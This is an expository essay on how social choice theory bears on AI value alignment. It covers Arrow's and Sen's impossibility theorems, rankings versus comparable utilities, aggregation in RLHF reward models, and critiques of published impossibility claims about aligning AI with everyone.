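# What value learning must record about individuals before their values can be aggregated

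## From individual values to a collective objective

Value alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose goals match what people value. In the simplest case, a system has one operator and should do what that operator wants. But AI systems also affect people who do not operate them. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call agreement with the operator's goals direct alignment, and agreement with the goals of everyone the system affects social alignment. A recommendation system that maximises engagement may do exactly what its operator asked and still polarise a country's politics. People want different things, so social alignment requires deciding what the system should aim at, a problem that does not arise with a single operator.

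In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) divides value alignment into three steps: extracting the values of individuals, combining them in a way that is acceptable to all, and producing an intelligent system that implements the combination. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord (2024) describes the same steps as eliciting values, reconciling them into an alignment target, and training the model.

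Yampolskiy assumes that some present or future method will learn people's values accurately, and he sets aside how a computer should represent them. He focuses on combining people's values, which he calls "the Hard problem of value alignment" and considers likely impossible to solve without sacrificing somebody's interests. He bases this view partly on research on voting, including work by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

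When a group with conflicting wishes has to settle on one option, somebody loses, no matter how a computer stores the wishes. Arrow's results raise a separate, narrower worry about rankings, which record only the order of a person's options. Whether the results apply to an AI system depends on whether it has learned only rankings, and Yampolskiy leaves that open. The choice of representation in the extraction step therefore restricts what the combination step can do.

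### What value learning produces

Value learning means inferring what a person values from choices, comparisons, ratings or other behaviour. The result is usually a reward function or utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. With demonstrations, the person performs a task and the system looks for a goal that would explain the performance, for example by inverse reinforcement learning. With pairwise comparisons, the person picks the better of two options. With ratings, the person scores each option, say from 0 to 10. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) adds critiques and comments in ordinary language to the list.

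Comparisons dominate in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these marks to predict how desirable a response is, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this treats the annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noise around a shared truth. That does little harm on tasks where people largely agree. But where they disagree about what is good, fitting a single reward model extracts their values and combines them in the same step, by a rule that the developers may never have examined.

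Some researchers have responded by calling for learning preferences person by person, or at least group by group. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, observe that this leaves open how to combine the preferences. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, provides a vocabulary for discussing that question.

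### Rankings, utilities and rules

A ranking, or preference ordering, is a complete and transitive order of the options. Complete means that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A ranking doesn't record how strongly the person prefers one option to another, so a trivial preference and a life-or-death one are recorded the same way.

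A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for better options. If only the order of the numbers is meaningful, the utility is ordinal, and 3, 2, 1 describes a person exactly as well as 1000, 2, 1. If it also makes sense to compare differences within one person (the step from C to B matters twice as much to her as the step from B to A), the utility is cardinal. A cardinal scale still has no natural unit or zero point, so multiplying all of a person's numbers by the same positive factor and adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change what they describe, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature.

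Every utility function yields a ranking, but many different utility functions yield the same ranking, so utilities can't be recovered from a ranking alone. A system that has learned only people's rankings will therefore have to collect more information from them if it later needs to know how far apart the options are in utility.

A profile is the list of all individuals' rankings, or of all their utility functions. An aggregation rule is a function that takes in a profile and returns a collective result, which might be a single winner or a social ordering of all the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes such a rule as a complete mapping from profiles to results, which one could write as a table with a row for every possible profile. Even three people who rank three options without ties can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and the rule must return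 a result for each.

Arrow required a rule to handle every possible profile, even though only one will turn out to be the real one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that he did so because people look for a rule before they know what the preferences are. AI developers are usually in the same position, since they have to write the code that combines values before the values come in.

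The information in the profile limits which aggregation rules can be applied to it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) sketches two ways of adding an explicit aggregation step to RLHF. In one design, a jury of evaluators ranks the responses to each prompt, an ordinal rule merges their rankings into a collective ranking, and the reward model learns from the result. In the other, a model learns to predict each individual's rating from features of that individual, and a cardinal rule merges the predicted ratings of a representative sample into a social rating. The second design could also use the jury's ordinal rule by converting its ratings to rankings, but the first could not average ratings because it collects only rankings.

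### Three people and three options

Suppose an AI system has to adopt one of three policies, A, B or C, and has learned the following utilities for the three people it serves. Each person assigns a utility of 0 to the fallback they would get if they failed to agree on a policy.

| | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | A, B, C |
| Person 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 | B, C, A |
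| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | C, A, B |
| Sum | 13 | 20 | 14 | B, C, A |
| Sum, with Person 3's numbers multiplied by 10 | 31 | 29 | 104 | C, A, B |

Each policy is ranked first once, second once and last once, so a rule that uses only the rankings and treats all people alike and all policies alike must declare a three-way tie. Adding up the utilities breaks the tie, because the sums are 13, 20 and 14. B wins comfortably, mostly because Person 1 likes it almost as much as A.

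Multiplying Person 3's numbers by 10 gives 20, 10 and 100. This changes nobody's ranking. It also preserves the relative sizes of Person 3's preferences, since the step from A to C is still eight times the step from B to A. But the sums are now 31, 29 and 104, so C wins by a wide margin and the social ordering becomes identical to Person 3's.

Multiplying Person 3's numbers by any factor above 5/3 is enough to put C ahead of B. If we instead multiply Person 1's numbers by 10 and leave Person 3's unchanged, the sums are 103, 101 and 23, so A wins. Any of the three policies can therefore come out on top, depending on whose numbers we multiply. Adding a constant to one person's numbers does not change the order of the policies. With 50 added to each of Person 3's original numbers, the sums are 63, 70 and 64.

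Person 3's numbers may be larger only because their questionnaire ran to 100 while the others' ran to 10. In that case, the two versions describe the same person and the switch from B to C is an accident of measurement. Or Person 3 may really care ten times as much, in which case someone who wants to maximise total utility should choose C. We cannot tell which is true from Person 3's numbers alone. Telling the two cases apart requires interpersonal comparability, the property that statements relating one person's utility to another's have meaning.

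The same ambiguity is present in more elaborate models. Wojtowicz and colleagues represent the collective objective as a weighted sum,

$$\bar{u}_w = \sum_n w_n u_n,$$

where $u_n$ is the utility function of person $n$ and $w_n$ is the weight that person receives. Multiplying $u_3$ by 10 has exactly the same effect on this sum as multiplying $w_3$ by 10. A designer who gives everybody equal weights has therefore not yet treated people equally in any definite sense, because the scales of the utilities may be doing the weighting.

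### The argument for comparable utilities

The economist Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that rankings carry too little information for satisfactory social choices. If one carries this reading over to AI, it becomes an argument about what value learning should try to learn:

1. No acceptable rule turns individual rankings into a collective ordering.
2. Utilities on private scales, with no comparison between people, do no better.
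3. Utilities that are comparable between people permit acceptable rules.
4. Value learning can supply such utilities.
5. Therefore value learning should aim for them.

Premise 1 rests on Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for ranking three or more options meets a certain short list of conditions. The proof is not in dispute, but the word "acceptable" in the premise is, because it stands in for these conditions, which Arrow himself described as value judgments. The relevant evidence is therefore arguments and cases that help one decide whether breaking one of the conditions is a real defect in a rule. Conitzer and colleagues, for example, conclude that rules for rankings should relax the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the social order of two options depends only on individual information about those two. This makes many usable voting methods available, and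 anyone content with one of them should reject premise 1 as too strong.

A theorem of Sen's supports premise 2 as well, and the stretched numbers in the table suggest why one might expect it. For this premise, the open question is whether the numbers that the learning methods produce are on private scales, or whether something in the method ties one person's scale to another's. The answer depends on how each method sets its units.

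Premise 3 is easier to establish in one respect, since it requires only one rule that works, and adding up comparable utilities works. Korinek and Balwit offer the sum of utilities as a possible objective for AI systems, then cite Arrow for the claim that no general method compiles individual preferences into rational social ones. These statements are consistent because the sum takes comparable utilities as its input, while Arrow's theorem is about rankings. The difficult part of premise 3 is the philosophical question of what it would mean for a utility of 10 for one person to equal a utility of 10 for another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prospects for an answer depend on what utility measures. Comparisons are harder to justify if it measures felt pleasure, which a person can experience only from the inside, than if it measures the satisfaction of desires or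 the possession of objective goods.

Social choice theorists have rarely had to defend anything like premise 4, because Sen's framework takes the utility functions as given, but a learning system has to infer them from behaviour. Part of the evidence is mathematical and concerns whether even unlimited data of a certain kind would determine the utilities. The rest is experimental and concerns whether people's answers are consistent and fit the models that turn them into numbers. Halpern and colleagues note that a developer who had the utilities could immediately find the response with the highest average utility. In practice, developers observe comparisons rather than utilities.

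The conclusion depends on further assumptions. One is that acceptable aggregation requires comparable utilities. They could be sufficient without being necessary, in which case information that is easier to obtain might be enough. Another is that everyone must share one objective, a need that Yampolskiy's own proposal would avoid by giving each person a separate simulated world.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that no training algorithm given only ordinal comparisons of responses can always select the most preferred of the feasible models. In their example, model B is better on two prompts out of three, by 0.2 each, while model A is better on the third by 100 because it fixes a dangerous medical error. B wins more prompts, but A has the larger total improvement. These numbers represent the preferences of a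 single party, the model's developer, and a footnote states that the paper does not aggregate across people. A private scale is enough for this purpose, since multiplying all of the developer's numbers by 10 leaves the same model on top. The result is therefore a reason to learn more than a ranking from each person, but it doesn't support the further claim that different people's numbers have to be comparable.

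## Rankings and Arrow's impossibility theorem

Suppose the AI system in the three-person example has learned only how each person ranks policies A, B and C, and none of the numbers. An obvious way to combine the rankings is to compare the policies two at a time and let the majority decide.

| Vote | For the first policy | For the second policy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Persons 1 and 3 | Person 2 | A |
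| B against C | Persons 1 and 2 | Person 3 | B |
| C against A | Persons 2 and 3 | Person 1 | C |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the votes form a cycle and don't yield an ordering. Whichever policy the system adopts, two of the three people prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), they can arise whenever there are more than two options.

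The system could run the votes as a knockout tournament, but then a developer who sets the schedule in effect chooses the policy. If A meets B first, A goes through and loses to C. If B meets C first, A wins, and if C meets A first, B wins.

The Borda count avoids cycles by awarding points for position. With three options, each person's favourite gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0. Here every policy gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, so all three tie. Every step down a ranking is worth one point, even though Person 1 loses only 1 unit of utility going from A to B and Person 2 loses 7 going from B to C.

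If Person 1 rated B at 2 instead of 9, nobody's ranking would change, but the total utilities would be 13 for A, 13 for B and 14 for C, making C the highest instead of B. A rule that receives only rankings must return the same result in both cases, so it cannot pick the policy with the highest total in both.

### The conditions and the theorem

Majority voting and the Borda count might just be poor rules. Condorcet, Borda and their successors studied particular rules one at a time. Arrow instead wrote down properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his conditions in the form that has since become standard:

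- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every possible profile of complete and transitive rankings, ties included.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ordering of the options, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers x to y, the social ordering puts x strictly above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if every person orders x and y the same way in one profile as in another, the social order of x and y is the same in both.
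- Nondictatorship: nobody is a dictator. A dictator is a person such that, for every pair of options and in every profile, whenever this person strictly prefers x to y, the social ordering puts x strictly above y.

Arrow's theorem states that with at least three options and finitely many people, no rule meets all five conditions.

Any four of Arrow's five conditions are compatible. Pairwise majority voting fails only social ordering, and the Borda count fails only IIA. A rule that always returns the order A, B, C fails only weak Pareto, and a rule that copies Person 1's ranking fails only nondictatorship. With only two options, majority voting meets all five conditions.

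Asking an AI system for only a best option instead of a full ordering does little to avoid Arrow's result. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for rules that return a single winner or a set of acceptable options. RLHF also needs more than a winner, because the reward model has to score every response.

### Why one person ends up deciding

The simplest proof in Geanakoplos's *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2005) shows that any rule that meets the other four conditions has a dictator. Below, B is any option and A and C are any two others.

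1. Suppose everybody ranks B either first or last. Then society must also put B first or last. If it did not, there would be options A and C such that society ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. Now let everybody move C to just above A. Nobody has to move A or C past B to do this, because B is at one end of every ranking. By IIA, society still ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so by transitivity it ranks A at least as high as C. But everybody now strictly prefers C to A, so weak Pareto requires society to do the same. This is a contradiction.

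2. Start from a profile in which everybody ranks B last. By weak Pareto, society does too. Now let people move B from last place to first, one person at a time. When everyone has done so, society must rank B first. At some point, therefore, one person's move causes B to leave the bottom of the social ordering, and by step 1 it goes straight to the top. Call this person P.

3. P is a dictator over A and C. Take any profile in which P prefers A to C, whatever the others think. By IIA, the position of B has no effect on how society orders A and C, so we can put B wherever it is useful. The last row of the table shows where to put it.

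| | People who moved before P | P | People who move after P | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before P's move | B first | B last | B last | B last |
| Just after P's move | B first | B first | B last | B first |
| Test profile | B first | A above B above C | B last | A above B above C |

In the test profile, everybody orders A and B as they did just before P's move, when society put A above B. Everybody orders B and C as they did just after that move, when society put B above C. By transitivity, society puts A above C, as P wants.

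4. P is also a dictator over pairs that include B, such as A and B. Repeat the argument with C in the role of B. This yields some person Q who is a dictator over A and B. But P's move in step 2 reversed the social order of A and B while everybody else's ranking stayed the same. If Q were someone else, the social order of A and B could not have changed. So Q is P, and P is a dictator over every pair.

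An older style of proof shows how the theorem arises from the majority cycle. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) presents it in terms of decisive groups. A group is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever all the group's members do. Suppose Persons 1 and 2 together are a decisive group. Both prefer B to C, so society ranks B above C. If society also ranks A above C, Person 1 has prevailed over the other two people on that pair. If it doesn't, C ranks at least as high as A, so B ranks above A, and Person 2 has prevailed over the other two people on that pair.

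By IIA, that person prevails on the same pair whenever the three people are divided over it in the same way. A further lemma extends this power to all pairs. Any decisive group of two or more can be split like this, so it contains a smaller decisive group. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive, and repeatedly shrinking it eventually leaves a single person. This step requires a finite population, because an infinite group could shrink forever without reaching one member.

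Power can't be divided by topic either. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009) proves for two voters that, under IIA, if one voter can change the social order of A and B and the other can change that of B and C, some pair of individual rankings produces a cycle.

### What the framework leaves out

Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. He concluded that a rule could not meaningfully use information about how strongly people prefer things, so he left it out of his profiles.

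Arrow's conditions allow a rule to use some information besides individuals' rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a transfer of money from Peter to Paul, which Peter opposes and Paul favours, whichever of them is rich. A rule can approve the transfer when Peter is rich and reject it when he is poor, because these are different pairs of options. An AI system could similarly use facts about the policies it compares, such as that one violates somebody's rights. But the theorem still applies, because its proof doesn't assume that the rule treats all options alike. Such facts can affect the social order of two options only when the dictator is indifferent between them. Extra information can help avoid dictatorship only if it is about the individuals.

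Rankings contain some evidence about strength of preference, but IIA prevents a rule from using it. Suppose Person 1 changes their order from A, B, C to A, C, B. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but B's Borda score drops from 3 to 2 while A's stays at 3, so A now ranks above B instead of tying with it. The Borda count in effect treats the option between A and B as a sign that Person 1 strongly prefers A to B. This may be a reasonable guess, but it is crude, as the steps of 1 and 7 units in the original example show.

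### Which condition to give up

Developers might avoid the theorem by restricting the domain, if they know that some profiles will never occur. Suppose the policies differ only in how cautious the AI system is, and each person has a favourite level of caution and likes a policy less the further it is from that level on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that pairwise majority voting then always produces an ordering if the number of people is odd, and the median person's favourite wins.

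Policies A, B and C don't fit this pattern, because each is somebody's last choice, and the middle policy on such a line would be nobody's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes makes people's preferences fit the pattern better. But this is a lot to hope for with a general-purpose assistant, since typical proofs of the theorem need only three options over which people might hold any combination of rankings.

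Weakening the social ordering condition gains little. One could require strict social preferences, but not ties, to be transitive. Sen showed that some rules meet this weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions, but Allan Gibbard showed that all such rules are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, society strictly prefers one option to another when all members of some group do, and each member can block a strict preference that goes against their own. If the group consists of all three people in the example, every pair of policies is tied, because they don't agree about any pair. An AI system that followed this rule would have no guidance on the questions where people disagree.

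Hardly anyone wants a dictator, and few people working on aggregation want a system that overrides unanimous preferences. The remaining condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which Conitzer and colleagues would relax. How much is lost by relaxing it depends on the options.

### Independence when the options are AI outputs

An election starts with a given set of candidates, but in RLHF the developer usually creates the options by sampling responses from a model. IIA prevents the collective ranking of two responses from depending on which others happen to be sampled. Suppose five annotators compare two responses, and A wins because three prefer A and two prefer B. Now the model also generates B′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Three annotators rank the responses A, B, B′ and two rank them B, B′, A. The Borda scores are 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for B′, so B wins. If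 the two annotators had instead put B′ last, A would have won by 8 to 7, even though every annotator would still have ordered A and B the same way. A developer could use such paraphrases to manipulate the result, and the same distortion could occur by accident if a model often repeats itself.

IIA also makes it easier to collect feedback. Nobody can rank all the responses that a language model might give, and under IIA, people's rankings of two responses are enough to determine their social order. Arrow later defended IIA on similar grounds, arguing that we can observe preferences among available options but not among unavailable ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though, this supports ignoring unavailable options, while IIA also excludes available options that people have already ranked. The political scientist Gerry Mackie made this point about the 2000 US presidential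 election. Preferences about Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to comparing Al Gore and George W. Bush, but Ralph Nader was on the ballot. Likewise, once annotators have ranked ten responses to a prompt, observability is no reason to ignore eight of them when comparing the other two.

Another argument for IIA is that it discourages dishonest rankings. Under the Borda count, a voter can help their favourite by insincerely ranking its main rival last, and proofs of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem link this kind of manipulation to breaches of IIA. Manipulation is a concern if the people giving feedback care about what the AI system will do, but less so for paid annotators with no stake in the answer, although they may still be careless.

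On the other hand, IIA rules out some considerations that look morally relevant. Suppose an AI system divides fruit between Ann and Bob. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, and the system is considering transferring one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann. The economist Marc Fleurbaey argues that it counts in favour of a division if neither person would rather have the other's share. To check this, the system must know how Ann and Bob rank the current division against one in which they swap shares. The swap is a third option, so under IIA the system cannot use this information when it compares the current division with the transfer.

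IIA seems most valuable when the options are an arbitrary sample that a developer controls. Even then, it is a stronger condition than the problem of paraphrases requires, since some voting rules that violate IIA are unaffected by adding near-copies of an option. The case for IIA is weaker for a short, fixed list of policies that everyone has considered, such as A, B and C, so premise 1 of the argument for comparable utilities is also weaker there.

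### Impossibility claims about AI

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. In Mishra's model, each annotator has a reward function and prefers whichever of two interactions with the AI earns the higher total reward. The aggregation rule receives only these rankings. Mishra requires the rule to satisfy Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), transitivity and nondictatorship, and he concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training AI systems that treats all annotators equally.

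Arrow proved something slightly different, that no rule meets all the conditions. The lack of a unique rule becomes a problem only after a developer has given up one of them, because many rules are then available and they can produce different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and a method called ranked pairs each produce a different winner. Mishra's proposal that developers should disclose their voting rules therefore seems sensible.

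Mishra illustrates the choice between rules with a profile in which 30% of annotators rank the options A, B, C, 45% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. These are the same three rankings as in the three-person example, and they again produce a cycle, in which A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 75 to 25 and C beats A by 70 to 30. Pairwise majority voting therefore selects no option, although Mishra says that plurality and majority rule select different options here.

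Mishra's use of Arrow's theorem depends on reducing the reward functions to rankings. The theorem as stated would not apply to a system that learned the reward functions themselves, though Sen proved a similar impossibility when each person's utilities are on a private scale. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Reddy reads Mishra as suggesting that social alignment is impossible, and contrasts this with Korinek and Balwit, who see no need to give up on it entirely.

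The more limited claim of Conitzer and colleagues, that rules for rankings must weaken IIA, follows from the theorem and later work. They leave open whether developers should collect rankings, ratings or something else. Standard RLHF already weakens IIA. A reward model assigns a number to every response, so its output is always a complete and transitive ordering, and some other condition has to fail. When developers pool comparisons from many people, IIA fails because the reward model then behaves much like a Borda count.

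Several other impossibility claims about AI do not depend on rankings, so a system that learned comparable utilities would still face them. Mishra's claim that no AI system can be aligned with everyone rests on a different theorem of Sen's, about individual rights. Sen's example was the right to have pink walls in one's own home even if the majority would like them white. Suppose at least two people each have such a right over some pair of options, meaning that society may not choose the option they reject. Sen proved that no rule with an unrestricted domain can respect these rights and satisfy the Pareto condition. The proof needs neither IIA nor transitivity. Knowing how strong people's preferences are would not remove the conflict, because the rights and the Pareto condition both depend only on who prefers what.

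Mishra's example does not produce this conflict. Annotators X and Y rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). X ranks them 3, 1, 2 and Y ranks them 2, 3, 1. X has the right to decide between 1 and 3, and prefers 3, so 1 is excluded. Y has the right to decide between 2 and 3, and prefers 2, so 3 is excluded. Choosing statement 2 then satisfies every condition, because neither of the other statements is better for both annotators. If Y's order were 1, 2, 3, there would be a conflict, because both annotators would prefer 1 to 2 and every statement would be excluded.

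Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also cite Arrow in *Mission Impossible*, but their main result uses none of his conditions. In their model, each cultural group judges every action in a given context as acceptable or unacceptable. A policy is universally aligned if it takes only actions that all groups accept, and it is not allowed to refuse to act. Habib et al. argue that moral disagreement makes such a policy impossible.

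The formal assumption about disagreement is too weak for this conclusion, because it requires only that one group accept an action that another rejects. If one group accepts actions 1 and 2 and another accepts 2 and 3, they disagree about actions 1 and 3, but a policy that always takes action 2 satisfies both. The result holds only when no action is acceptable to everyone, and then it is true by definition. Better information about people's values cannot create an acceptable action where none exists. It might still help a system find the least harmful action, but the result doesn't address that question about aggregation.

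Habib and colleagues then replace the yes-or-no judgments with values between 0 and 1. Each of $N$ groups gives its favourite action a value of 1 and every other group's favourite a low value $\varepsilon$, and it is satisfied if the expected value reaches a threshold $\tau$. A policy that picks among the favourites with equal probability gives each group

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}.$$

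With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.4$, an equal lottery over three groups' favourites barely satisfies each group. With four groups, each group's expected value falls to 0.325 and none is satisfied. The paper calls this universal misalignment and treats the equal lottery as the policy that maximises social welfare. But all of the favourites have the same total value, so every lottery over them produces the same social welfare, including one that always picks the same group's favourite and satisfies that group completely. The universal failure therefore comes from requiring equal probabilities, not from maximising welfare.

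Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) sets Arrow's theorem aside because its constraints may not apply to AI systems. It draws instead on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist with different levels of well-being. Philosophers have proved that no complete and transitive ordering of such outcomes satisfies all of a small set of intuitive ethical principles. Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not maximise a single, certain objective function. He proposes objectives that leave some outcomes unranked or spread probability over several orderings. The population ethics theorems assume that different people's well-being can be compared, so better value learning would not avoid them.

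## Cardinal utilities without comparison between people

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, so an AI system might try to learn that too. Suppose it learns how far apart policies A, B and C are for each of the three people, each on a private scale, but not how the scales relate to one another. Premise 2 of the argument for comparable utilities is that this extra information does not help. Testing the premise requires knowing exactly what a private scale contains.

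### Measuring utility with lotteries

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to construct a cardinal utility from choices alone, provided the choices include lotteries, which yield one option or another with known probabilities.

Person 1 ranks A first, B second and C last. Offer them either B for certain or a lottery that yields A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. They will take the lottery if $p$ is close to 1 and B if $p$ is close to 0. Suppose they switch at 8/9, where they don't mind which they get. Now give A a utility of 10 and C a utility of 1. These two numbers are arbitrary, except that A's must be higher. B must then have the same utility as the lottery that Person 1 likes equally well:

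$$u(B) = \tfrac{8}{9}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{9}\times 1 = 9.$$

This is the number in the three-person example. Person 2, whose middle policy is C, would switch at 2/9, and Person 3, whose middle policy is A, would switch at 1/9.

The number 9 is useful because it also predicts other choices, as long as the person's preferences among lotteries obey four axioms. The preferences must be complete and transitive. They must also be continuous, meaning that for any lottery ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. Finally, they must satisfy independence, meaning that if the person likes one lottery at least as much as another, this stays true when we mix each with a third lottery in the same proportions.

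By independence, Person 1 would not mind if we replaced B in a coin toss between B and C with the lottery they like equally well. The coin toss is therefore as good to them as a 4/9 chance of A with C otherwise, so they prefer it to a 40% chance of A with C otherwise. The same substitution reduces any lottery over the three policies to some chance of A with C otherwise, so Person 1 always picks the lottery with the higher expected utility.

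Real people may not satisfy continuity or independence. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) points out that most people prefer £1,000,000 to £999,999 and either sum to a kick in the teeth. But few would trade a certain £999,999 for a gamble between the million and the kick, however good the odds. The evidence against independence is stronger. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) notes that experiments have found systematic violations of it.

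Even a person who obeys every axiom reveals only a cardinal scale, with its arbitrary unit and zero point. In the words of *Measure of Morality* (2025), the utility function is "unique up to a positive affine transformation", from $u$ to $au + b$ with a positive $a$. What stays the same is the ratio

$$\frac{u(B)-u(C)}{u(A)-u(C)} = \frac{8}{9}.$$

Person 1's choices determine this ratio, but no choice between lotteries would show whether moving from C to A matters more to Person 1 than moving from B to C matters to Person 3.

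### Why Arrow's theorem still applies

Sen replaced Arrow's rankings with utility functions. His social welfare functional is a rule that turns every profile of utility functions into one social ordering. To express the idea that scales are private, he required the social ordering to be invariant when we replace each person's $u_i$ with $a_i u_i + b_i$, where every $a_i$ is positive and the constants may differ from person to person. Adding utilities violates this requirement, because multiplying Person 3's numbers by 10 changed the winner from B to C.

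The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Sen with proving in 1970 that cardinal utilities alone do not avoid the impossibility. The proof shows that a functional that meets the invariance requirement and IIA can use only rankings.

Let $u$ and $v$ be two profiles in which each person orders options $x$ and $y$ the same way, however different the numbers are. For each person who is not indifferent between $x$ and $y$, choose

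$$a_i = \frac{v_i(x)-v_i(y)}{u_i(x)-u_i(y)}, \qquad b_i = v_i(x) - a_i u_i(x).$$

The two differences have the same sign, so $a_i$ is positive. The transformed utility $a_i u_i + b_i$ equals $v_i$ at both $x$ and $y$. For anyone indifferent between $x$ and $y$, setting $a_i = 1$ and using the same formula for $b_i$ gives the same result. We write $u'$ for the transformed profile.

1. By the invariance requirement, society orders $x$ and $y$ in $u'$ as it does in $u$.
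2. IIA now says that the social order of $x$ and $y$ depends only on people's utilities for those two options. These are the same in $u'$ and $v$, so society orders $x$ and $y$ in $u'$ as it does in $v$.
3. Society therefore orders $x$ and $y$ the same way in $u$ and $v$, although these profiles need only agree on who prefers which.

The functional therefore depends only on people's rankings, and it satisfies Arrow's original version of IIA. His other conditions carry over unchanged. With at least three options and finitely many people, Arrow's theorem then implies that somebody is a dictator.

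Multiplying Person 1's utilities of 10, 9 and 1 by 8 and subtracting 70 gives 10, 2 and −62, which describe the same person. The gap between A and B is 1 on the first scale and 8 on the second, so the utilities of A and B alone don't show whether the gap is large or small. It is small only relative to the distance to C, and IIA does not allow a rule to use C when ranking A and B.

So premise 2 is correct if we keep all of Arrow's conditions, but it is less damaging for someone who has already decided to relax IIA. The Borda count scores every middle-ranked policy as halfway between a person's worst and best. A rule with access to private cardinal scales can instead use the fact that Person 1's middle policy lies 8/9 of the way from their worst to their best, and Person 3's only 1/9 of the way.

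### When society ranks lotteries too

The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that an impossibility would remain even if society also had to rank lotteries, and Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved a version of the conjecture. This matters because Sen's result might seem to depend on comparing plain options two at a time, where a private scale adds little. A rule could make more use of the cardinal information when ranking lotteries.

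They used a cardinal independence condition, which says that society's preferences among lotteries over a set of options may depend only on individuals' preferences among lotteries over that same set. A rule that ranks lotteries over A, B and C may therefore use the ratios 8/9, 2/9 and 1/9, but nothing about a fourth policy, D. Again, any continuous rule that satisfies both this condition and a Pareto condition has a dictator. According to Brandl and Brandt, the theorem needs at least four options.

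To add up private utilities, a rule must first pick one version of each person's numbers. One natural proposal, which fails, is to set everybody's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. Comparing two cases shows how it fails. In the first, everybody rates D at 5, between their best and worst policies. In the second, Persons 1 and 2 rate D at −90 and Person 3 rates it at 1, while the other ratings stay the same.

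| Sum of rescaled utilities | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody rates D at 5 | 1.11 | 1.89 | 1.22 | 1.33 |
| Persons 1 and 2 rate D at −90, Person 3 at 1 | 2.02 | 1.99 | 2.84 | 0 |

The winner changes from B to C, although nobody has changed their mind about any lottery over A, B and C. D is now so bad for Persons 1 and 2 that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the differences between their utilities for the other policies shrink to almost zero. Person 3's differences stay the same size and therefore determine the winner. Anyone who can add a terrible option to the list can therefore change which policy wins.

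On the other hand, a terrible option can be evidence of what is at stake. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, thinks Arrow was wrong to impose IIA at all, and blames the influence of logical positivism on economics. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, retell Pearce's example of five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer option x, which gives them 1001 toys each, to option y, which gives them 1000 each. The fifth has a fatal illness that y would cure, and dies horribly under x.

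Peitler and Schlag add options in which one of the other four children dies instead. The four children's preference for one more toy becomes tiny compared with their preference for not dying, and y ranks higher. But using each child's death as a common measure assumes that death is about equally bad for each of them. That is plausible, but no child's choices between lotteries could establish it. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 makes a similar assumption and is itself a choice of weights.

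They also point out that Arrow implicitly assumed that social preferences do not change with the menu of available options. Sen had questioned this assumption with the example of a diner who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. If one relaxes either menu independence or IIA in the ways that Peitler and Schlag propose, while strengthening Arrow's other conditions, the only rule left is a sum of utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

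Relaxing transitivity is less promising. Brandl and Brandt show that even then, if individuals have von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences, a rule that treats them alike can satisfy Arrow's IIA and Pareto conditions only when everyone divides the options into two classes, good and bad. In that case, the rule is approval voting.

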